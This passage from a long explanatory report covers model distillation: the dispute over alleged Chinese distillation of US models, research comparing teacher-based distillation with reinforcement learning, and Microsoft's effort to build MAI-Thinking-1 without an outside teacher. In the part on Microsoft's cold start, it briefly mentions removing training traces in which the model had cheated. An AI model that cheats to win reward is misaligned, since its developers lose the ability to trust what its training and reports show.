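Chinese critics see the accusations as a pretext. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) says the United States has a pattern of alleging intellectual property theft and then imposing sanctions. An analysis from Fudan University describes the April memorandum as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease over China's open models. Bessent's quick threat of sanctions gives this reading some support, but the accusations could be true even if the US government has a strategic motive for making them.

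A more general objection is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Johnson writes that these developers relied heavily on material from the open internet, and that critics and several lawsuits accuse them of taking almost all of it without consent or payment. After Anthropic's announcement in February, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

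Just Security concedes that this scraping may often have broken websites' terms of service, but rejects the comparison. It argues that the Chinese laboratories deliberately got around access restrictions with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that they operate in an adversary country where commercial AI can reach the military. American courts can hold an AI company liable for copyright infringement, but US prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. The government's interest in national security also does not depend on whether the victims behaved well.

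The point about fraud is the most persuasive. A company that opens accounts under false identities has deceived the seller, whereas a program that downloads a public web page does not usually pretend to be someone else. The difference is smaller when a crawler ignores a site's stated terms. The points about China and the courts depend on who is distilling, so they would not help OpenAI object to xAI, an American company it can sue.

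In other respects the comparison favours the distillers. A customer who buys answers through an API pays for each token, even if the contract forbids training on them, while many writers received nothing for the text that crawlers collected. Both practices can also take business from the source. People may use a model trained on a programming forum instead of visiting the forum, and customers may use a student model instead of its teacher.

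Suppose a programmer posts a solution on a forum, Claude learns from it, and a Chinese model later learns from Claude's version. The programmer agreed to neither step. If Anthropic calls the first step learning and the second theft, it needs a reason beyond the fact that someone's work helped build a rival product. False accounts and a broken contract are good reasons, but ownership of the answer is a poor one, since the experts Shen cites point out that a model's output is not copyrighted, whereas much of its training text was.

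## How much of a student's ability comes from its teacher

Critics and supporters of distillation both assume that a teacher supplies much of its student's ability. Researchers have tested this by training copies of the same base model in different ways. They found that a teacher can raise a student's scores a lot, but that the gain depends at least as much on the student as on the teacher.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

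Early results suggested that students mostly copied style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published two months after Alpaca, fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons with ChatGPT's answers, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

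Benchmarks gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix made both models worse at factual questions but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without this training also used a list 13% of the time. The student with the most data used one 81% of the time, almost as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt (83%). Its share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident answer for a correct one, which is also a reason to doubt Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher.

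The last row of the table shows that training on about 6,000 targeted examples closed seven of the eleven points between the 13B student and ChatGPT. So even in 2023, a student could learn a narrow ability from its teacher. Broad imitation failed because the conversations covered only a tiny part of what ChatGPT could do. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset closer in size to a pre-training corpus, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models. They also acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

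### What reasoning traces changed

In 2023, ChatGPT's answers gave results and brief explanations. Later models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed users long reasoning traces, including false starts and checks. A student trained on such traces can learn a way of working that applies to new problems, but it learns little from an answer to a factual question beyond the fact itself.

The OpenThoughts project measured how far this could go without any RL. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report scores for successive students of seven billion parameters:

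| Student | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

More data explains only part of the rise, because the project also chose better questions and changed teachers. OpenThinker3-7B beat the next-best model with open data by an average of 2.1 points across twelve tests, although that model had received both fine-tuning and RL. A student can hardly succeed at competition mathematics through style, so these gains are real ability.

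The project team tried many ways of removing bad answers from the training set, including checks by another model. Although such filtering is common practice, none of the methods improved the student significantly, and for mathematics none worked better than discarding answers at random. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain plenty of useful reasoning.

### R1's student against reinforcement learning alone

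RL might have produced the same gain as distillation, so a gain from distillation does not show that the developer needed a teacher. The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two methods on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without RL, on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

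| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that RL on a smaller model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. This is strong evidence that the 32B student learned abilities from R1 that a long RL run did not produce.

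A larger base model needed a teacher much less. RL alone raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the distilled 32B student. DeepSeek had earlier tried RL on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on that test. A small base model rarely produces a good long solution, so RL has little to reinforce and a teacher helps more.

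Even the "RL alone" column may include help from other models, because a base model's pre-training text can contain reasoning traces posted online. DeepSeek therefore repeated the RL experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently produce reasoning in a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output, though this one scored far below R1's students.

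In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a base model on only 920 examples of teacher text, and it clearly outperformed versions trained by RL alone. The distilled model more often tried multiple approaches to a problem and kept track of its own progress. With so few examples, it probably learned little new mathematics and instead learned how to use what it already knew.

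RL can also outperform distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) trained several base models on the same questions with either RL or distillation, and RL did better in almost every case. The main teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, itself trained with RL, and it was a much weaker teacher than R1. DeepSeek's result therefore depends on a teacher far more capable than the student.

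### New abilities or more reliable ones

An influential explanation for DeepSeek's result is that RL only makes a model better at what it can already do, while a teacher adds new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$.

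Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ shows which problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts. The invented example below, with one easy and one hard problem, shows how RL can raise pass@1 but lower pass@$k$ at large $k$.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easy problem | 50% | 95% |
| Success per attempt, hard problem | 1% | 0.01% |
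| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems. For 24 of them, at least one answer was reached by valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not account for the result.

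A model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's outputs beat the base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can widen the range of problems a model can solve, and that the RL methods of the time did not.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, accept the pattern but explain it differently. They trained a student only on a teacher's answers to questions the base model could already sometimes solve, then compared it with DeepSeek's student. Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's could solve a meaningfully wider range of problems. They argue that learning a teacher's reasoning style has much the same effect as RL, and that the range widens only when the teacher's answers bring in new knowledge. But DeepSeek's student had also trained on a very large and varied set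 of answers, so knowledge was probably not the only difference. They are still right that comparing RL with distillation is unfair to RL, which has to work with whatever the model already has.

They also explain why models lose the ability to solve hard problems during RL. If all eight attempts at a hard question fail, that question contributes nothing to the update, and the easier questions in the batch determine how the weights change. After RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in their experiment could no longer solve about a sixth of the test questions it had previously solved one to four times in 256 attempts.

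But the same model's answers had improved in quality. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RL-trained version's answers raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained version's 74.8%. If RL had merely selected answers that the base model already gave, the two sets of answers should have been about equally useful for training.

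Later work has weakened the claim that RL adds nothing new. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a reply from the developers of ProRL, a method for longer RL runs, who argue that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems became solvable within 256 attempts after RL, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising.

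RL still seems to contribute mostly reliability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts an improvement as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at a problem and got all of them wrong. By that standard, RL mainly helped models finish their answers and get them right more consistently, and rarely let them solve something new. The standard can undercount new knowledge because it excludes problems on which the base model didn't finish eight attempts. It can also overcount it, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that even very large numbers of attempts give only an approximate picture of what a base model can do.

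Distillation does not always add abilities either. Yue and colleagues studied a student that had trained on text written by its teacher. But *Solving Without Stopping* found that on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores, mostly made students more reliable at problems they could already solve. A teacher's own text can show a student steps it would never have written, and later RL can then train the student to use those steps reliably. Javaheri and colleagues saw this pattern in their small models, where distillation improved pass@k at high $k$ more than RL did, while RL improved accuracy on a single attempt more.

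### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

The best model available is often not the best teacher, so a teacher's contribution depends on more than its own ability. Guha and colleagues had three teachers answer the same mathematics questions and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers from each. The student of QwQ-32B averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests and the student of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.8%, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on several benchmarks, including by 23 points on one set of science and mathematics questions.

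In a larger study, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) varied the students too. They had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the 55 pairings.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
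|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 40.2 | 18.2 |

A model with 4 billion parameters matched or beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher for four of the five students. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored almost as well as R1 but was a poor teacher for all five.

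The student's base model affected its score more than the choice of teacher did. Changing the teacher moved Qwen-3-14B's score by up to 23 points, but among students trained on R1's solutions, scores ranged from 28.1 to 77.1. LLaMA-3.1-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen-3-4B, yet it scored more than 30 points lower after both trained on the same solutions from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking. The training set had only 5,000 problems, and a million examples might have narrowed the gap between students.

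Researchers have found several reasons why a strong teacher can be a bad match for a student. One is that the teacher may leave out steps the student needs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers, one of which had also been trained to keep its reasoning short. The two teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but switching to the one with shorter reasoning lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%.

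Very long or advanced reasoning can also be too hard for a small model to learn from. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that students already specialised in mathematics usually had less difficulty, and that base models had more than instruction-tuned ones. Armandpour and colleagues measured how well a teacher's scores pointed towards correct answers. A student with 0.6 billion parameters got the most useful guidance from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution, while a student with 1.7 billion could learn well from the larger Qwen3-8B on one of the tests.

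How closely the teacher is related to the student also matters. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that various models had written without a prompt. The student gained most from its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came next, ahead of text from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Text from a LLaMA model helped least and often did harm. Developers normally distil answers to chosen prompts, so the exact ranking may not carry over. However, GPT-OSS's poor results as a teacher of Qwen and LLaMA models fit the same pattern.

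Yang and colleagues propose a way to predict a good match before training. They run a teacher's solution through the student and record two things for each token: its rank among the student's predictions, and its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. Their score for a solution is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

and lower is better. Suppose the student gives a token a 90% probability and ranks it first. Its ratio is 9.5, because the student already knew what to write and learns almost nothing. A token with a probability of 0.1% and a rank of 50 has a ratio of 7.2, because it is foreign to the student. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of only 0.9. The student would not usually have written it but had it close at hand. Across the five students, this score had an average rank correlation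 of 0.86 with performance after training (in absolute terms), better than the older measures Yang and colleagues tried. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests a more direct check: show the student the first part of a correct solution and count how often it can finish the job.

A similar problem occurs in pre-training. Apple's scaling study found that a teacher can be too strong for its student, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) adds that weaker teachers can improve stronger students. Giving a teacher more parameters or more training sometimes made the student worse.

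*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), however, found that the mismatch was not universal and that a stronger teacher's advantages could outweigh it, partly because such a teacher provides more usable training data. It recommends the stronger teacher when the candidates differ substantially, once the developer has checked that distillation helps at all. Similarly, in Yang's results, the second-weakest teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, produced the worst students. When all the candidate teachers are well ahead of the student, how well a teacher suits the student matters more than how it ranks among them.

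*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose public training data includes data from OpenThoughts. Lambert reports that both the Olmo and OpenThoughts projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that developers would not have expected. He adds that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them. If so, losing access to the newest closed model may set a laboratory back less than the model's owner expects.

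### Reasoning passes on more easily than facts

The type of ability matters too. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained students with one billion parameters on a mixture of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first part rewards the student for predicting the actual next token, and the second for matching the teacher's probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher has no influence. The teachers were instruction-tuned models from the same OLMo-2 family, with up to 13 billion parameters.

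When the students started from random weights, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. The same distillation method still improved reasoning when applied in mid-training to a student already trained on four trillion tokens, but no setting matched ordinary training on factual recall. Both experiments used the same data mixture, so the difference must come from the student's state when distillation began.

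He and colleagues trace it to the teacher's confidence. A teacher usually predicts the next step in a calculation with high confidence, but an obscure date with much less. Suppose a text gives the year a small town was founded. Ordinary training pushes the student towards that year, while a teacher that is unsure of the date spreads its probability over many years and weakens that push. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push towards the correct token was about half as strong for the facts on which the teacher was least confident. By the start of mid-training, the student had already learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident, but 5% of those on which it was least confident. The facts the student still had to learn were therefore mostly ones the teacher could not help with.

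Using the teacher only where it is confident avoids most of the loss in factual recall. With a 7B teacher, this method raised average reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. After both models received the same post-training, reasoning was still 32% higher and recall was no different. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it suits developers who distil their own models or open-weight ones.

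These results fit with the failure of broad imitation in 2023, when training LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations did not improve its knowledge of facts. A student has to learn each fact separately, but it can use one procedure for solving equations on many problems. The "new knowledge" in Kim and colleagues' explanation is mathematical and can also be reused in many solutions, so their explanation is consistent with weak transfer of isolated facts.

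### Does the teacher matter less as reinforcement learning grows?

In August 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, Lambert argued that distillation is becoming less important to the performance of leading open models. He was replying to Ben Thompson, who thought it was becoming more important. Lambert accepted that a teacher is very useful when a developer moves into a new domain. His example was a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A developer could collect prompts, have a frontier model answer them and use the answers for a first round of fine-tuning.

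In his view, most of the work comes after that round. Before developers scaled up RL, fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement over the base model. Now that RL contributes much more, the teacher's share is smaller. Finding good prompts is often the hardest part of fine-tuning, and a developer can collect them without a teacher's answers.

Some researchers hold nearly the opposite view and credit distillation with most of the first 90 points of a strong model's performance. The 32B model distilled from R1 is evidence for this view, since it reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 with no RL of its own. Thinking Machines' Inkling is closer to Lambert's description when measured by compute, but the small share of compute used on the teacher's data may understate the teacher's influence.

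The two sides may also be measuring different things, since a teacher's contribution can be counted as the points gained during fine-tuning on its traces or as the points the final model would lack without it. In an invented example, a model scores 10 before post-training and 50 after fine-tuning on a teacher's traces. If a short RL run then brings it to 60, the teacher accounts for 40 of the 50 points gained, or 80%. If a longer run brings it to 85 instead, the teacher's share falls to 53%, although its data contributed the same 40 points. But if the same base model would have reached 70 with the longer run and no teacher, the teacher added only 15 points to the final score.

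Lambert's argument about shares is convincing within its limits, but he doesn't measure that last figure. Those who credit distillation with the first 90 points don't measure it either if they rely on scores from successive stages of a single training run.

### An experiment that could decide

Training two copies of one base model, only one of them with a teacher's data, would measure how much difference the teacher makes. The same test would check Microsoft's claims about imitation. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 cannot show how much a teacher contributes, because there is no otherwise identical model that learned from an outside teacher.

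For such a test, the base model's pre-training text should contain no output from reasoning models, which outsiders can check only if the data is public, as it is for Olmo 3. The copy without a teacher should practise on the same prompts, for instance by fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, so that the test measures the value of the teacher's answers and not of the prompts. Researchers should then put both copies through a long RL run and record accuracy and pass@k throughout. Ideally, they would repeat the test in a domain where the base model is weak, since Lambert expects a teacher to help most there.

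If the two copies ended at the same level, the teacher would have saved time and money but added no lasting ability. If the copy with a teacher stayed ahead through RL, that would support those who credit the teacher with much of the result. If the copy without a teacher overtook the other, Microsoft and ByteDance would have good evidence that imitation limits later progress.

Javaheri and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment. They compared RL alone with distillation followed by RL, using the same mathematics questions and models of up to three billion parameters. The distilled models performed better, and some could also solve a wider range of problems given many attempts. The benefit of distillation therefore remained after RL, at least in small models and after a fairly short run. A teacher should also help small models most, since DeepSeek's 7B and 16B models gained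 nothing meaningful from RL alone, while its 671B model gained more than 60 points. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model of Kimi K3's size, which would require a laboratory to pay for a second frontier-scale RL run.

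## Whether a capable model can be built without an outside teacher

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is the best-documented attempt to build a strong reasoning model without an outside teacher. It has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token, and performs roughly as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model of the same period. A capable model can therefore be built without fine-tuning on answers from another company's model. Stricter definitions of "without a teacher" are harder to meet, because text from other companies' models is now common on the web and Microsoft used outside models to sort its data.

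### Pre-training on human text

Microsoft AI pre-trained its base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens. More than half were code, about a fifth were science and mathematics, and 15% were general web text. Microsoft AI did not deliberately include any model-written text, which left it short of some kinds of data. For example, it had only about 300 billion unique tokens of good mathematics, so it repeated them more than five times on average during training. A developer that accepts model-written text could have had a teacher model write more mathematics.

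Microsoft's mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens. The company reused its pre-training text and raised the share of science and mathematics to 35%. From its PDFs it selected technically correct documents that analysed a problem, and left out those that only stated facts. Worked arguments in textbooks and papers were therefore the closest thing to a reasoning trace that the company deliberately gave the base model. Other developers increasingly introduce reasoning traces before fine-tuning. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, reports that many leading laboratories now build private datasets from the strongest models, partly to solve the cold-start problem.

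Microsoft AI's final pre-training run used 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for roughly 510 hours, or three weeks. This estimate is based on the company's report of 51 hours of overhead, about a tenth of the total. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $17 million. The whole programme cost much more. Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose the mixture of data, and had already trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. One of its later RL jobs used 4,864 newer chips. A company without an outside teacher has to pay for these experiments as well as for the run that produces the released model.

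### What replaced the cold start

RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce, so most developers first fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions. Microsoft began RL from a model that it says had never been trained on reasoning traces, and used several other measures in place of a teacher's examples.

The simplest was a prompt that Microsoft took from DeepSeek's R1 paper. It describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem before answering, and it marks where the reasoning and the answer belong. The prompt ends just after the marker that opens the reasoning. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the most natural continuation here is reasoning.

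Microsoft also chose problems that the model could already solve sometimes. The software first collected 16 attempts at each problem and went on only if between 5% and 80% succeeded, which means 1 to 12 successes. It then collected a full group of 128 attempts and trained on the problem only if 10% to 80% of those succeeded. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success in the first 16 attempts is

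$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

so the software usually drops the problem at that point. If the problem does get through, it will almost certainly fail the 10% test. It becomes useful only once the model has improved on easier ones. This works only with a very large supply of problems, and Microsoft had more than five million in science and mathematics.

Microsoft first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens, because a weak model gains little from a long attempt, then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. It also penalized long attempts, more heavily on easier problems. At the settings it used for most of the run, an attempt that filled the limit lost 0.2 points of reward on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only 0.025 on one it solved 10% of the time. The model therefore learned to be brief on easy problems, while it could still explore hard ones at length.

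A model that has to find its own methods must also keep trying different things, but its answers tend to become more alike during RL. Microsoft adjusted the training rule to prevent this. Let $r$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The rule stops rewarding increases once $r$ passes an upper limit:

$$r \le 2.5 + k$$

The software measured the variety of the model's choices after every step. When variety was too low, it raised $k$ by 0.25, up to a maximum of 2.5, so unusual tokens that had led to success could gain probability faster. When variety was too high, it lowered $k$ again. Microsoft AI found that this worked better than the usual method of giving the model a bonus for variety.

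Once the first run had produced good solutions, Microsoft fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them and resumed RL. The copy learned to reason in the company's normal chat format without DeepSeek's prompt. This step served as a cold start, but an earlier version of the same model had written the examples. Microsoft later repeated the step, using about a million traces each time. It could also remove traces in which the model had cheated, so that the next version did not learn to cheat the same way.

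Samples of the model's reasoning show how it improved. One competition problem was to find the sum of three values that satisfy a condition. An early version guessed values by combining numbers from the question, and answered 704. A later version derived four candidates, checked each, discarded the one that broke the condition and gave the correct answer, 240.

### The precedent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

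DeepSeek had already shown that RL could produce reasoning without a cold start. In January 2025 it published R1-Zero, which it made by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL alone. The rewards came from rules that checked the answer and its format, so no other model graded the attempts.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, which is partly why DeepSeek gave the released R1 model a cold start. Microsoft's model also began using foreign words as its reasoning grew longer, and this tended to happen when training was becoming unstable. Much as DeepSeek had done, Microsoft added a small reward for keeping to one language. Each non-English word reduced that reward by 0.5% of its full value, so 200 such words removed it entirely.

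Microsoft took the approach further than R1-Zero by applying it to agents, general conversation and safety, and by releasing the result as a product. Microsoft's training data also probably contained less text written by other models. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 report that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not added such text on purpose.

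### Three specialists and a merge

Microsoft trained three specialists from the same mid-trained model. The first covered science, mathematics and competitive programming. The second learned to use tools and repair software. For its tasks, Microsoft started with 102 million code changes on GitHub and produced 265,617 working environments in which tests could show whether a repair had succeeded. The third covered helpfulness and safety, where judgements of quality replace tests.

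The company then fine-tuned one model on traces from all three specialists. It had to balance the mixture by number of examples because the specialists' traces varied widely in length. General conversation and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens. Microsoft AI reports that this imbalance did no harm.

A short final round of RL improved the model's safety and style and made it less likely to refuse harmless requests. Microsoft kept some science and coding problems in that round because the model otherwise slowly lost its ability to reason about complex tasks. Every trace in the merge came from Microsoft's own models, so this part of the process needed no outside teacher.

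### How good the model is

The table compares MAI-Thinking-1 with models from about the same time. The other models' scores come from their developers, and a dash means the developer published none. GLM-5.1 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0% | – | – | – | – | 99.8% | 95.6% |
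| AIME 2026 | 94.5% | 95.3% | – | 96.4% | – | – | – |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 84.9% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 92.7% | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 86.2% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 92.8% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7% | – | 93.5% | 89.6% | – | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5% | – | 80.6% | 80.2% | – | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 52.8% | 58.4% | 55.4% | 58.6% | 57.7% | 53.4% | – |
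| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0% | 69.0% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 65.4% | 59.1% |

MAI-Thinking-1 is strong at mathematics and close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it trails most of the other models elsewhere. It did worst on Terminal-Bench because Microsoft did not train it in environments built around command-line work. In a blind comparison on 1,276 everyday tasks, human raters preferred its answer to Sonnet 4.6's 49% of the time and Sonnet's 45% of the time. Against Opus 4.6, it won 43% and lost 52%. Newer models are now much better than all of these, so MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a company can get close to the leading models without an outside teacher, but not that it can catch up completely.

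The closest comparison with a model that did have a teacher is Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which came out a month after MAI-Thinking-1 and is about the same size. Inkling's post-training began with data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models. It scored 2.6 points higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on AIME 2026, 3 points higher on GPQA Diamond and about 4 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified. But it also used more computation in pre-training, about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations compared with about $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ for MAI-Base-1, at six operations per active parameter per token. The extra computation alone could explain gaps of that size.

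A comparison with Moonshot gives more support to the idea that a teacher helps. Microsoft tested how well several base models predicted text that it had kept out of training. MAI-Base-1 did slightly better on all four tests than Moonshot's Kimi-K2 base model, which is almost the same size. But Kimi K2.6, a finished model from the same family as Kimi-K2, beat MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven benchmarks for which both have scores. Moonshot's advantage seems to have arisen after the original pre-training, when a teacher's solutions would help most. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting millions of answers from Claude. Other explanations are possible, since Moonshot had released several reasoning models by then and Microsoft none, and Moonshot may have continued to train its base model between versions.

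### What ByteDance's ranking can show

ByteDance's Seed-2.1 Pro model ranked 16th on a coding leaderboard in July 2026, behind Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Some ByteDance employees blamed such results on the company's refusal to distil from stronger models.

The ranking cannot isolate that cause, because the companies differ in many other ways. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's architecture with a large gain in efficiency. The companies also train on different data and run RL on different tasks, and any of these could account for a difference in coding. A rank also doesn't show the size of the gap, since sixteenth place may be a few points behind fifth or many. And ByteDance has not described Seed-2.1 Pro's training in enough detail to establish that it involved no outside models.

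Comparing ranks also leaves out the models at the top. A developer in the lead has no stronger model to learn from, although it can still learn from a rival's model that is better at a particular task. So at least some laboratories have taken the lead without depending on a better teacher. They had more money, computing power and experience than most companies trying to catch up, and ByteDance's problem may be a shortage of one of these.

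### Text by other models on the web

Any developer that trains on recent web pages also trains on text that other companies' models wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026, and corrected for errors made by the software that detects such text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

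Microsoft's collection of web pages ended in September 2025. Working backwards at the recent rate gives an estimated share of about 16% of pages containing text written or edited by a model by then. The share of words that came from models is smaller, because the figure counts whole pages and includes those that a model only edited.

Model-written text is less common on websites that many important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by this measure and found that in August 2026 the share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer that favours well-known sites therefore avoids some of it without trying. Microsoft discarded the lowest-quality 70% of its English web pages, which probably removed a good deal of model-written text.

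Filtering out the rest is difficult. Microsoft scored pages with its own detector, had people inspect the results, and removed websites that contained a lot of model-written text. This could miss single model-written pages on sites otherwise written by people. Public detectors are also unreliable in some conditions. Visokay and colleagues found that one of them, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the model-written text in languages other than English. They could still estimate the overall share by correcting for the known error rate across millions of pages, but this correction doesn't help a training filter, which has to classify each page separately.

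A filter that catches most model-written text may still let billions of tokens through. Suppose, as an invented example, that 160 of every 1,000 pages contain such text, and a filter removes 90% of them along with 5% of the other pages. That leaves 16 pages with model-written text and 798 without, so the share falls from 16% to about 2%. Microsoft trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. If 2% of that came from other models, it would be 90 billion tokens, nine times as much as a fine-tuning set of a million long answers. If the filter caught only half of the affected pages, the share would be 9% and the total about 400 billion tokens.

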